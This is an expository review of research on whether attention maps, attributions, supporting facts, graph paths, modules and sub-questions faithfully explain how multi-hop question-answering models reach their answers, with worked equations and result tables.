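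In *Question-Aware Memory Network for Multi-hop Question Answering in Human-Robot Interaction*, Li, Alazab and colleagues (2021) made a similar argument from a single map. Their model answers questions from a database of linked facts. The example asks for the religious belief of Archduke Johann of Austria's mother's father. The answer requires three facts: his mother was Maria Louisa of Spain, her father was Charles III of Spain, and Charles's religion was Catholicism. The heat map has one row per step, and the largest weights move from "mother" to "father" to "religious belief". Li and colleagues write that the model focuses on the correct words as a person would, and they credit this for most of its improvement over earlier models.

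The equations show what the map leaves out. At step z, the model compares a query vector with the stored facts and takes a weighted sum of their contents, o_z. It then compares o_z with the words of the question to get a second set of weights, p_i, and forms the next query:

q_(z+1) = o_z + Σ_i p_i h_i,

where h_i is the vector for word i of the question. The heat map displays only the weights p_i. Which facts the model reads depends on the other set of weights, which the map doesn't include. A row that highlights "father" is therefore compatible with the model having read the wrong person's father, or several people's fathers at once.

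Li and colleagues also tested a version of the network without attention over the question. On three-hop questions from the same dataset as the archduke example, accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 90.2%. It fell more on two other sets of questions, by 6.0 and 8.4 points. The attention helps, but a network without it can answer nearly as many questions like the archduke example.

### Why a large weight may not identify the cause

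An attention layer computes a weighted sum. If position i has the vector v_i and the weight α_i, the output is

o = Σ_i α_i v_i,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Different weights can produce the same sum. Suppose three words have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Then

0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) + 0 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5)

0 × (1, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) + 1 × (0.5, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5).

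If the three words are "Honolulu", "Laysan" and "island", the first map looks like two-hop reasoning and the second like a search for any island. If the rest of the network receives only this sum, both sets of weights lead to the same answer, even though the network used only one of them.

How much a word contributes to the output also depends on the length of its vector. A word with weight 0.9 and vector (0.01, 0) adds 0.009 to the output, while a word with weight 0.1 and vector (5, 0) adds 0.5, yet the map would shade the first word nine times as heavily.

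In most models, v_i also contains information about other words, which earlier layers mixed in. Suppose an earlier layer built the vector at "Laysan" from 60% of Laysan's original vector and 40% of Honolulu's. A later map could show all the weight on "Laysan" and none on "Honolulu", even though the output contains information about both. When answering a multi-hop question, the model may have combined the two facts before the layer shown in the map, so a map with only one dark word doesn't prove that the model skipped a hop.

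### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested how much these problems matter in practice. They reasoned that if attention weights explain an output, the words with the largest weights should also matter most by other measures, and changing the weights substantially should change the output. They trained models with a single attention layer on tasks such as classifying film reviews, recognizing diagnoses in medical records and answering questions. Most of their analysis covers recurrent models, which process the text word by word in both directions before applying attention.

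Three of the tasks came from bAbI, a set of simple reading tests with a 40-word vocabulary, and require one, two or three facts. Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight and compared this ranking with two others. One ranks words by how much the output changes when each is deleted. The other ranks them by gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.

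| Facts needed | Accuracy of recurrent model | Attention and gradient, recurrent model | Attention and deletion, recurrent model | Attention and gradient, model without mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Two | 48% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Three | 62% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.76 |

For the two-fact task, a τ of 0.17 means that attention and the gradient rank about 59% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The last column is for a simpler model in which each word's vector contains no information from the other words. Its attention agrees with the gradient far better, which supports the idea that mixing information between words causes much of the disagreement.

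The two-fact result is weaker evidence about hops than it looks, because the recurrent model got more than half of those questions wrong and in many cases may not have done any two-hop reasoning for the weights to reflect. Wrong answers can't explain the low τ on the one-fact task, however, where the model was always right and τ was still only 0.23.

Kendall's τ also counts every pair of words, including pairs irrelevant to the answer, which could hide good agreement about the few words that matter. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but reply that the same noise should affect a comparison between deletion and the gradient, yet those two measures generally agreed much better than either did with attention.

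They then changed the weights directly. In one experiment, they shuffled the weights among the words 100 times and recorded the median change in the output, which was often small even when one word had originally received a very large weight. In another, a program searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the output. For a negative film review, the original map highlighted "waste", and the program found weights that highlighted "was" instead without changing the model's prediction. There were exceptions, such as medical records that did indicate diabetes. A few words in those records gave strong evidence for the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

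Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to this search in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace had set each weight freely, independently of the parameters that compute it. A trained model may never produce the weights that highlight "was" for any review. Jain and Wallace concede that such weights might be unlikely under the model's own parameters.

In their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter also proposed four tests for deciding when attention can serve as an explanation. In one, they trained models to use different attention weights, so that the alternative weights came from a working network. They still found alternatives, which *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a summary of the dispute, takes as a sign that attention is not always faithful. Their objection therefore weakens the original experiment more than its conclusion.

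Much of the disagreement is about what an attention map is supposed to explain. The map accurately records the weights that one layer used, even if other weights would have produced the same answer. But saying that a model used Honolulu to find Laysan implies that the answer depended on Honolulu. That claim depends partly on whether the model would have given the same answer with its attention elsewhere.

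Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided some of the difficulty by erasing weights instead of inventing new ones. They worked with models that sort texts by topic or rating, set selected weights to zero, scaled up the rest so that they again added to 1, and checked whether the model changed its decision. These are the results for recurrent models that attend to whole sentences:

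| Dataset | Decision changed after erasing the largest weight | Decision changed after erasing a random weight |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

The largest weight mattered more than a random one, so attention is somewhat informative. But in at least 85% of cases, the model made the same decision without the sentence its map would have highlighted most. Some of these texts probably contain several sentences that each reveal the topic or rating, so removing one may not change the decision.

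Serrano and Smith therefore also erased weights one after another until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, erasing the largest weights first should change the decision quickly. In every model that mixed information between words or sentences, erasing weights in gradient order changed the decision sooner than erasing them in attention order at least 1.6 times as often as it changed the decision later. In models without mixing, the decision changed after far fewer erasures, and attention did about as well as the gradient. This agrees with the last column of Jain and Wallace's results.

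A model's builders can also make its attention map misleading on purpose. *The elephant in the interpretability room* notes that Pruthi and colleagues proposed a method for producing deceptive attention weights in 2020. Mixing is one way this could work, because a model can carry information from a word it is supposed to ignore into the vector of a neighbouring word, then attend to that neighbour. This is a reason for caution about attention maps in general, though it doesn't mean that ordinary training produces deceptive ones.

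Most of this dispute concerns classifiers with one attention layer. None of the experiments tested whether a series of attention maps follows the hops of a question, and only bAbI involved chaining facts. The results apply to multi-hop readers mainly because those readers also use weighted sums of vectors that each mix information from several tokens.

### Can a highlight predict what the model will do?

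A good explanation should help us predict what happens when the highlighted text changes. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021) built a test on this idea in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* and applied it to HotpotQA. They used a RoBERTa reader with an F1 of 77.2 and several attribution methods, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the answer.

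In one example from Ye and colleagues, the question asks whether two films are both documentaries, and the reader correctly answers "yes". Two common methods that score individual words highlight "documentary" in both descriptions, so a user would naturally infer that the reader compared the two words. Ye and colleagues then replaced one or both with "romance". Unlike most of the changes discussed so far, these should have changed the answer if the reader was making that comparison. It still answered "yes" every time, so the highlights were plausible but misleading about what the reader was doing.

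Other methods score pairs of words, such as a word in the question and a word in the text. One of these starts from attention but doesn't take the weights at face value. If A is the model's attention weights and F its output, the attribution of each weight is

A × ∫₀¹ ∂F(αA)/∂A dα.

The method scales the attention weights from zero (α = 0) to their actual values (α = 1) and adds up how strongly the output responds to each weight as they increase. A weight of 0.9 that never affects the output scores zero, although it would be very dark on an ordinary map. Ye and colleagues adjusted the method to scale one layer at a time, because attention in lower layers helps determine attention in higher ones. For the film question, a pairwise method gave little importance to "documentary", which is consistent with the reader's behaviour.

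To compare the methods, Ye and colleagues measured how strongly each one highlighted the words they were about to change. If a method's score for those words was above a threshold, they predicted that the model's answer would change. They tested this on yes-or-no and bridge questions from HotpotQA and on SQuAD questions with added false sentences. For the bridge question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, they added a sentence naming Robert Lewandowski as the World's Best Striker of 1992. Pairwise methods predicted the model's behaviour better than single-word methods in all these settings, and the adjusted attention method did best.

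These scores are somewhat inflated, since Ye and colleagues report the best accuracy that any threshold could achieve, and a user with one highlighted question cannot know the right threshold. The results also give little support to ordinary heat maps. The successful method uses attention weights, but it scores each one by its effect on the output, which a heat map does not show.

### What happens to attention when documents move or disappear

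A large language model produces far more attention maps than these earlier readers. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and every head has its own set of weights, so one token produces 1,024 different maps. Getting a single map means choosing a head or averaging over many.

*Masking in Multi-hop QA* averages attention across the heads in each layer and measures how much the answer tokens give to each document. When Qwen2.5-7B answered MuSiQue questions correctly, the document for the last hop received the most attention. The gap in attention between that document and the others was smaller when the model answered incorrectly.

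The researchers then shuffled the documents 20 times for each question and recorded the "peak", the most attention any one document received, for each order. The median peak was 2.22 for correct answers and 1.72 for incorrect ones. The study's formula can't give a value above 1, so these figures must be on some other scale, but the comparison still makes sense. Keeping the answer from whichever order had the highest peak raised accuracy from 28.6% to 33.7%.

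Attention therefore contains some information about whether an answer is right, but that doesn't make it an explanation, since Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary display of random highlights would predict correctness even better. The pattern also partly reflects document position. The peak tended to be highest when the last-hop document was near the end of the context, and the distractor that received the most attention was usually the final document.

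Removing the first-hop document is a more revealing test. Because the model might already know the first-hop answer from training, the researchers first asked it that question without any text, then separated the questions by whether it knew the answer. When a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on MuSiQue didn't know the first hop of a two-hop question, removing the first document lowered its score from 63.9% to 36.2%. Yet the removal had little effect on the model's attention to the last-hop document. On questions with three or four hops, attention to the remaining documents was almost unchanged.

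For the island question, this would mean that the Laysan paragraph is shaded about equally dark whether or not the Honolulu paragraph is there. A user who saw only that shading couldn't tell whether the answer was supported by both paragraphs or only one.

The model's accuracy fell too much to conclude that it ignored the first document. Information from that document may already have entered the vectors of the last one, which a causal mask allows if the first-hop document comes first in the text. The answer token could then give the last document the same attention weight as before but receive different information from it.

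Changes in spacing fit this account. When the documents were in chain order and next to each other, attention was highest for the last hop and decreased back towards the first. When five distractors separated each pair of gold documents, the first-hop document received the second most attention, after the last. The researchers suggest that over longer distances the last document retains less information from the first, so the model has to go back to it. They didn't test this hypothesis by changing the vectors. But the attention results do show that the order of shading can change with the layout of the text when the question and the hops stay the same.

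### Heads whose role researchers have tested

A raw attention map shows where each head attended. To find out whether a head affects the answer, researchers have to change what the head does while the model runs. In activation patching, they run the model on two versions of a text, copy a head's output from one run into the other, and see how the prediction changes.

The heads with the most noticeable maps are not necessarily the ones that matter. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced 30% of the tokens in Wikipedia text with random ones and studied the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 model. They measured how much more widely each head spread its attention after the change. They also restored each head's original output to see how much of the model's predictive ability returned.

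Some heads tend to promote whatever word they attend to, and Chan and colleagues scored each head for this copying behaviour. The score correlated at only 0.13 with the change in the spread of attention, but at 0.74 with the recovery. A tendency to continue repeated sequences correlated much more closely with the change in spread, at 0.57. A reader comparing maps before and after the change would therefore probably have noticed different heads from those most closely linked to recovery. GPT-2 is an old, small model and the texts contained no questions, so this is only indirect evidence about multi-hop answering. Chan and colleagues also caution that their correlations don't prove that copying causes the recovery.

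Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, applied patching to models that answer from a supplied passage. They searched for a circuit, a small set of components that together produce a behaviour. The procedure has four steps:

1. Change the answer in a passage. For "Where is Vinson Massif located?", a language model wrote a passage about the mountain, and the researchers changed its location from Antarctica to Africa. If the model answers "Africa", it must be using the passage instead of its memory.
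2. Run the model again with unrelated names in the question and passage, so that "Africa" becomes an unlikely answer.
3. Copy one head's output from the second run into the first. Keep the later components at their original values, so that only the head's direct effect on the answer counts.
4. Measure the probability of "Africa" again. The lower it is, the more the head matters.

Patching about ten heads together was enough to bring the average probability of the passage's answer below 5%. Some of these heads spread their attention widely. A few concentrated it on the words of the answer, and Basu and colleagues used one such head to locate evidence. For each token that the model writes, their method returns the part of the passage where that head's attention is highest. They compared these passages with HotpotQA's marked evidence:

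| "Hops" | F1, Vicuna-7B | F1, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Basu and colleagues don't define a hop for these figures. HotpotQA questions combine two paragraphs, so the higher hop counts may refer to supporting sentences instead of reasoning steps. The groups also differ greatly in size, particularly above two hops. Still, the scores suggest that one head finds less of the evidence as the amount needed grows. This makes sense because the head was chosen for attending to the answer.

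A high F1 here would not establish faithfulness either. The evidence that the head affects the model's answers comes from the patching experiment, which used single-fact questions like the one about Vinson Massif.

Even a head that passes this test can highlight text that the model didn't use. In a second set of passages, Basu and colleagues replaced the answer with a dash, so that the model had to answer "Antarctica" from memory. The evidence-locating head still gave high attention to the dash.

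The researchers strengthened attention to the passage by multiplying the largest raw attention score in it by ten, in every head of the three most important layers. The models then took their answer from the passage on 92% of the questions they had been answering from memory. So attention to the passage can control the answer, but at its normal strength it hadn't done so on these questions.

Basu and colleagues describe the circuits for using the passage and for using memory as largely separate. But in their lists for Llama-3-8B, six of the fourteen heads in the passage circuit also appear in the memory circuit, including one of the two they show attending cleanly to the answer. Some overlap is expected because the memory list is several times longer. The overlap is still a reason not to treat activity in one of these heads as proof that the answer came from the text.

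In a multi-hop question, an attention head that copies "Laysan" into the answer would look the same whether the model had first identified Honolulu or had only matched the words "808 nmi northwest". Any first hop would have to act through earlier components or through information already present at the word "Laysan".

Basu and colleagues also searched Llama-3-8B for components that influence the ones that directly affect the answer. They found a set with a strong combined effect, but they found no use for it in locating evidence. They had built their circuit from questions that need only one fact, so they recommend using multi-hop questions to search for a new one.

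## Do supporting facts, sub-questions and graph paths show how the answer was reached?

Users of an attention map have to guess which facts the model combined. Supporting facts, graph paths and sub-questions are more explicit, but they can still be wrong about how the model reached its answer, depending largely on the system's design. If the part that chooses the answer receives only the listed evidence, the answer must come from that evidence, but if it also receives the rest of the text, it can choose an answer without using that evidence. This applies both to explanations that list facts and to those that list operations, a distinction Thayaparan and colleagues draw in their survey.

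### Right answers with the wrong supporting facts

DFGN, the reader that links entities in a graph, predicts its supporting facts before its answer. Xiao and colleagues feed these predictions into the layers that choose the first and last words of the answer, so the answer can depend on them. But the same layers receive all the text that DFGN selected for reading, so it can copy its answer from a sentence it did not list as evidence.

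The scores that Ding and colleagues report show how often the answer and the facts disagree. Joint EM counts only the right answers that come with exactly the right set of sentences, so the share of right answers with a wrong set is

(answer EM − joint EM) / answer EM.

On the original questions, about 39% of DFGN's correct answers came with the wrong set of supporting sentences, calculated as (55.9 − 33.9) / 55.9. Under the reasoning-chain attack, which adds a misleading sentence to every paragraph, the share was about 88%, or (25.6 − 3.0) / 25.6. The same scores can also be used to calculate how often the answer was wrong but the set of sentences was right.

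| Reader | Right answers with wrong facts, original text | Right answers with wrong facts, under attack | Wrong answers with right facts, original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA's first model | 80% | 98% | 14% |
| DFGN | 39% | 88% | 43% |
| SAE | 31% | 56% | 51% |

These mismatches cast less doubt on a model's reasoning than Ding and colleagues claim, because one extra sentence is enough to make a set wrong. They argue that a model shouldn't be able to find an answer without enough evidence. But if DFGN lists the Honolulu sentence, the Laysan sentence and one copy of the false sentence about Guangzhou, it has identified all the true evidence and still gets no credit for an exact match.

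The supporting-fact F1 doesn't settle the matter either, because a low score does not show that the model missed the true facts. A model that listed both true sentences and ten copies of the false one would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/12, for an F1 of 0.29. DFGN averaged 0.27 under attack, though it discards some paragraphs before reading and so may not have seen all ten copies.

Ding and colleagues also found that 89.2% of the wrong predictions included the added sentence among the supporting facts. They give no such figure for the answers that stayed right, so we can't tell how many of the 88% had all the true sentences plus a false one and how many lacked a sentence that the answer needed.

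The last column of the table is better evidence that the two outputs are only loosely connected. DFGN found exactly the right sentences for 61% of its right answers, but also for 43% of its wrong ones. Some of the answers marked wrong probably differed from the gold answer only in wording. Even so, a user who saw a perfect set of sentences would have learned fairly little about whether the answer was correct.

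### Deleting the listed sentences

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2020), in *F1 is Not Enough! Models and Evaluation Towards User-Centered Explainable Question Answering*, looked for mismatches between a model's answers and its listed evidence without using the crowd workers' labels. They retrained an improved version of HotpotQA's first model, which predicts the answer and the supporting facts with separate outputs. For 11.55% of the development questions, the model copied its answer from a sentence it had not listed as evidence. Another 67.48% of answers came from a listed sentence. Some of the rest came from article titles, which HotpotQA never counts as supporting facts.

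They then deleted up to four of the listed sentences, starting with the one the model considered most relevant, and asked the question again. In a separate run they deleted up to four sentences that the model had not listed. If c_rel is the share of answers that changed in the first run and c_irr the share that changed in the second, their fact-removal score is

FARM = c_rel / (1 + c_irr).

A model that depended entirely on its listed facts would score 1, assuming no other sentence repeated the same information. For the retrained model, c_rel was 77.1% and c_irr was 16.4%, which gives a score of 0.66. Removing most or all of the listed facts therefore left the answer unchanged in nearly a quarter of cases, while removing sentences the model had treated as irrelevant changed the answer in about a sixth.

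The 77.1% is weaker evidence of multi-hop reasoning than it may seem. This model has to copy its answer from the text, so deleting both the Honolulu sentence and the Laysan sentence may leave it nowhere to copy "Laysan" from. Its answer would then change even if it had never used the Honolulu sentence. Checking the first hop would require deleting the Honolulu sentence alone.

Schuff and colleagues also asked 40 people to judge whether answers to 25 HotpotQA questions were correct. Each person saw answers and supporting facts from one of four sources: the retrained model, a model that answers only from the facts it has selected, a model trained with a penalty for mismatches, or the gold labels. Compared with the retrained model, the model trained with the penalty raised the share of correct judgements by 10.8%, and the model that answers only from selected facts raised it by 9.2%. People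 also accepted fewer wrong answers from both of these models.

The penalized model achieved this with a lower supporting-fact F1 than the retrained model (75.6 versus 79.3). It listed more sentences, so its precision was lower but it left out fewer of the needed ones. Agreement with the crowd workers was therefore a poor measure of how much the sentences helped people.

Schuff and colleagues conclude that their scores predict people's behaviour better than F1 does. The evidence is weak, because they compared the rankings of only three models. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so two unrelated measures have a one-in-three chance of ranking them in the same or exactly opposite order. The models also gave different answers, and some wrong answers may have been easier to spot.

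Citations by language models raise a similar problem. A model writes one token at a time, so a citation it adds after an answer can't have influenced that answer. The cited passage may still have influenced it, because the passage was in the prompt. One way to check is to delete the passage, ask again and see whether the answer changes.

When Tao and colleagues deleted the marked evidence for one hop of HotpotQA questions, recent models usually kept their correct answers. This suggests that even citations that look perfect would often fail this check, though the models may still have used that evidence when they had it.

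A citation tool could also point to text that the model didn't use. For example, a tool based on Basu and colleagues' evidence-locating attention head could cite the dash that had replaced the answer, even though the model had answered from memory.

### Does the answer depend on the graph path?

Xiao and colleagues present DFGN as an imitation of how a person reasons step by step, and say that it can produce "interpretable reasoning chains". To get a chain, they multiply the values that the network gives to entities and to the links between them. For the island question, the score of the correct path would be

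m₁(Hawaii) × α₁(Hawaii → Honolulu) × m₂(Honolulu) × α₂(Honolulu → Laysan),

where m is how strongly the network selects an entity at a given step and α is the share of that entity's information that goes to the next one. If the four values were 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the path would score 0.216. A question has about 175 such paths on average, and the one with the highest score becomes the explanation.

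These paths often miss the marked evidence. In 31.3% of the development questions, at least one supporting sentence contained no entity the program had recognized, so no path could reach it. On the remaining questions, the best path touched every supporting sentence only 7.4% of the time, and the ten best paths together did so 41.0% of the time. This test is lenient, because a path touches a sentence if it visits any entity there. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless describe the paths as reliable.

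A path that misses the marked sentences could still be faithful, since the model may have used other evidence. The greater problem is that information can reach the answer without following any path. After each step in the graph, DFGN updates its representation of the text by

C_t = LSTM([C_(t−1), M E_t]),

where C_(t−1) is the previous representation of every word, E_t contains the updated entities, M matches entities to words, and the LSTM is a network that processes the result in order. The words' previous vectors go forward together with the information from the graph. DFGN can therefore match "808 nmi northwest" in the text and choose "Laysan" even if the graph contributes nothing useful.

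Removing both graph steps lowered DFGN's answer EM only from 55.4 to 53.4, so the model answered nearly as many questions correctly without the graph. The order in which DFGN selects entities also partly reflects its training. Xiao and colleagues trained the network to start from entities in the question and spread outward along the links, so we would expect a sensible-looking sequence whether or not the answer depends on it.

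Shao, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Is Graph Structure Necessary for Multi-hop Question Answering?*, rebuilt DFGN with the larger language network RoBERTa. One of their example questions is which river runs past the hotel where Rand Paul held a 2016 presidential campaign event. One sentence places the event at the Galt House, and another places the Galt House on the Ohio River. The graph links the two mentions of the hotel, which seems to be the connection a reader needs.

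They trained the model with and without the graph. For each version, they tried both fine-tuning RoBERTa and keeping it fixed while training only the layers above it.

| RoBERTa during training | Joint EM with graph | Joint EM without graph |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable | 45.91 | 45.98 |
| Fixed | 36.45 | 32.26 |

The graph made no difference when RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the task. It added about four points when RoBERTa's weights were frozen, but that gain didn't require one, since replacing the graph with two ordinary Transformer layers, like those in RoBERTa, gave a joint EM of 36.23.

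The two designs are closely related. In the graph, the new vector for entity i is based on a weighted sum over its neighbours,

h_i = ReLU(Σ_k α_ik h_k), with k limited to the neighbours of i,

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. If every entity is a neighbour of every other, this becomes ordinary attention among all the entities. The links only restrict which entities can exchange information, and a network with enough training can learn to ignore the irrelevant ones. When Shao and colleagues removed the restriction but kept the entities, joint EM fell only from 35.79 to 35.41.

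These results show that a model can answer equally well without a graph, but not that a model trained with a graph ignores it. The model without a graph may have learned to make the same connections in other parts of the network. Shao and colleagues did find attention heads in RoBERTa that link related entities, though they picked out these heads by searching for that pattern. Testing whether a trained model uses its graph requires changing the graph while keeping the model fixed.

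### Answers that survive a scrambled graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, did this with models that answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and science. The models use ConceptNet, an existing database of links between concepts, instead of building a graph from supplied paragraphs. ConceptNet records, for example, that a child may be found in a classroom. Each model combines a vector for the question text with a vector for the relevant part of the graph, and the paths that receive the most attention serve as its explanation.

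Raman and colleagues trained two such models, RN and MHGRN, on the original graph and fixed their parameters. They then altered every link and tested the models again. One method replaced each relation with the least plausible alternative. Another deleted all but ten links in the whole database. A third used a program that learned to choose implausible relations while keeping the model's accuracy high. The researchers also replaced the graph's vector with zeros. The table gives accuracy in percent on two question sets, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA.

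| Graph available at the test | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| All but ten links deleted | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Relations chosen by the program | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
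| None, model trained on text only | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

On OpenBookQA, the models were about as accurate with almost no links left in the graph, so a path such as "child, found in, classroom" can't have been essential to their answers. Even with the graph's vector set to zero, RN kept 2.8 points of its 4.8-point lead over the text-only model, and MHGRN kept 4.4 of its 6.0 points. More than half of the graph's apparent benefit therefore didn't require a graph at test time. Training with the graph may have changed how the models handled the text.

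On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, implausible relations and deleted links wiped out the benefit of the graph, so the models did use its contents there. Only the program's choices preserved any of the lead over the text-only model, keeping just over half of it. The program had received rewards for bringing the model's predictions closer to the right answers, so its relations may have given the model useful signals even if they made no sense to people. This is evidence that the model uses relations differently from people, not that it ignores them.

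The paths weren't very plausible either. Three people rated paths from 0 to 1 for questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. With the original graph, paths averaged about 0.36 for making sense and only 0.08 to 0.11 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed with one another only slightly. They also rated a path for every answer option, including the wrong ones, which probably lowered the relevance scores. A fairer test would have used only the paths for the answers the model chose.

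### Modules that don't do what their names suggest

A modular network seems to avoid these problems because each module passes its output to the next, but the sequence of modules is a record of the reasoning only if each module does the job its name suggests. For the statement "All the dogs are black", a program might find all the dogs, filter out those that aren't black, count each group and compare the totals. Jiang and Bansal's Find and Relocate modules apply the same idea to HotpotQA.

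Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested this by marking the correct output of individual modules. They used 536 examples from NLVR2, where a model decides whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and 215 from DROP, where many questions about a passage involve numbers. Neither dataset tests reading across documents, and the study didn't test Jiang and Bansal's network.

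For NLVR2, they compared the objects each module selected with the ones people had marked. They gave the network the correct program, so any mismatch came from the modules.

| Version of the network | Accuracy on NLVR2 | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar network without modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
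| Restricted counting, separate word vectors and extra training | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The highest possible F1 was 0.89, because the network could select only from regions that another program had proposed. The version with the flexible counting module was almost as accurate as the network without modules, but its modules' outputs corresponded poorly to the modules' names. In one case, the module that should have found the llamas in a picture selected none. In another, the counting module gave the correct total of three even though the module before it had produced meaningless selections.

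Subramanian and colleagues identify two ways in which one module can end up doing another's work. First, a flexible counting module receives a detailed description of the image as well as the list of selected objects, so it can learn to find and filter the objects itself. Second, a word's vector can contain information from the words around it. The module that should find every car receives the vector for "car", but in the phrase "red car" that vector may already contain information about "red". The module can then select just the red cars, leaving the filter nothing to do. In a HotpotQA network, the vector for "capital" could similarly contain information about the island 808 nautical miles away.

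A module may have a low F1 because it does its intended job badly, not because of this kind of substitution. The most faithful version scored 0.71 at finding dogs but only 0.05 at finding safety pins, which are small and rare in the training data. Each answer is either true or false, so the network will also get some right by chance after a mistake. The scores still rule out reading the program as a description of what happened inside the less faithful versions.

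On DROP, training some modules directly on intermediate results lowered the error in module outputs from 11.2 to 6.5, and answer F1 rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. This training also helped the network handle unfamiliar combinations, raising F1 from 32.3 to 78.3 when the training questions asked for maximums and the test questions for minimums. On NLVR2, however, the version with the least faithful modules tended to generalize best.

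### Sub-questions as a guide for users

Sub-questions can help people judge an answer even when the model did not use them to produce it. In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) trained T5-base, a small language model, to answer HotpotQA questions from the gold paragraphs. They did not train it on sub-questions. They then asked it each sub-question separately.

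One question asks for the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded Ignite! Learning. The sub-questions are who the businessman is (Neil Bush) and who his mother is (Barbara Bush). Even if the model answers both correctly, it didn't use those answers to answer the original question. The supporting text mentions only one mother, so the model could have found Barbara Bush without identifying the businessman.

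The replies still gave some indication of whether the main answer was right. T5 answered 85% of the sub-questions correctly when it had answered the main question correctly, and 64% when it had not. To test whether people could use this difference, Xie and colleagues showed 50 participants a selection of 100 questions and asked them to predict whether T5's answer to each was right. T5 had answered half of the questions wrongly, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

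When people saw only the question and T5's answer, they were right 58.2% of the time. Adding the sub-questions without replies made no clear difference (56.6%), but adding T5's replies as well raised accuracy to 63.5%. People were still too trusting. The reported accuracy and recall imply that they accepted roughly 55% of the wrong answers with this help, compared with about 67% without it.

Xie and colleagues treat people's ability to predict a model's performance as evidence that an explanation reflects the model. But people could predict better just by noticing that a wrong answer to a sub-question often accompanies a wrong main answer. The study is better evidence that sub-questions help people spot wrong answers than that they describe how T5 reached its answer.

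Their usefulness also depended on good sub-questions. In the main experiment, a model that had received hints about each question wrote the sub-questions, and a filter removed poor results. When Xie and colleagues instead used three existing programs to split the questions, people's accuracy was between 53.1% and 58.3%, which was no real improvement over seeing the question and answer alone.

Some systems use their sub-questions to reach the answer. DecompRC, one of the three programs, inserts its first answer into the next sub-question. For a question about the French name for the war in which the Prussians occupied a pavilion near Paris, the second sub-question includes the name "Franco-Prussian War". A wrong first answer can therefore change the text the system reads at the second step.

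But the second step may still not use the first answer. Given "What island is located 808 nmi northwest of Honolulu?", the reading model could find the island by matching the distance and direction alone. An experimenter could test this by replacing "Honolulu" with "Denver" in that sub-question. If the model still answered "Laysan", the second step would not have needed the first answer, even though the system passed it along.

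## Can the intermediate step be found inside a language model?

Unlike DecompRC, a language model that answers immediately doesn't write a sub-question that an experimenter could change. If someone asks it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it may reply with just "Austin". If it identified Texas first, it did so in the vectors passed between its layers. To check any explanation of the answer, we need to know something about those vectors.

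Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning. They usually study it with questions that a model must answer from memory, so that no supplied paragraph can mention the bridge entity.

### Reading a vector and replacing it

Inside a language model, each token has a vector called a hidden state, which every layer revises. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. A method called the logit lens applies this final step early. If h is a hidden state from a middle layer, then

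p = softmax(W h)

gives a probability for each token, where softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A high probability for "Texas" suggests that the vector already contains information about Texas. The method can fail in early layers, whose vectors may not be in the form that W expects.

Patchscopes avoids this by having the model describe the vector in words. An experimenter runs the model on the Dallas question, copies the hidden state at one word and layer, and inserts it into a second prompt in place of a dummy word. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a second prompt that describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in turn and ends with the dummy word. If the model continues with a description of Texas, Texas can be decoded at that word and layer.

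Decoding shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, an experimenter can replace the hidden state while the model is answering, as in the activation patching of attention heads. For the Dallas question, the replacement could come from the same question about Oakland, where the hidden state should represent California. If the answer changes to "Sacramento", the hidden state affects the answer. Random noise would be less informative because it could ruin the answer for many reasons, whereas "Sacramento" is the answer we would expect if the model looks up the capital of whichever state the vector represents.

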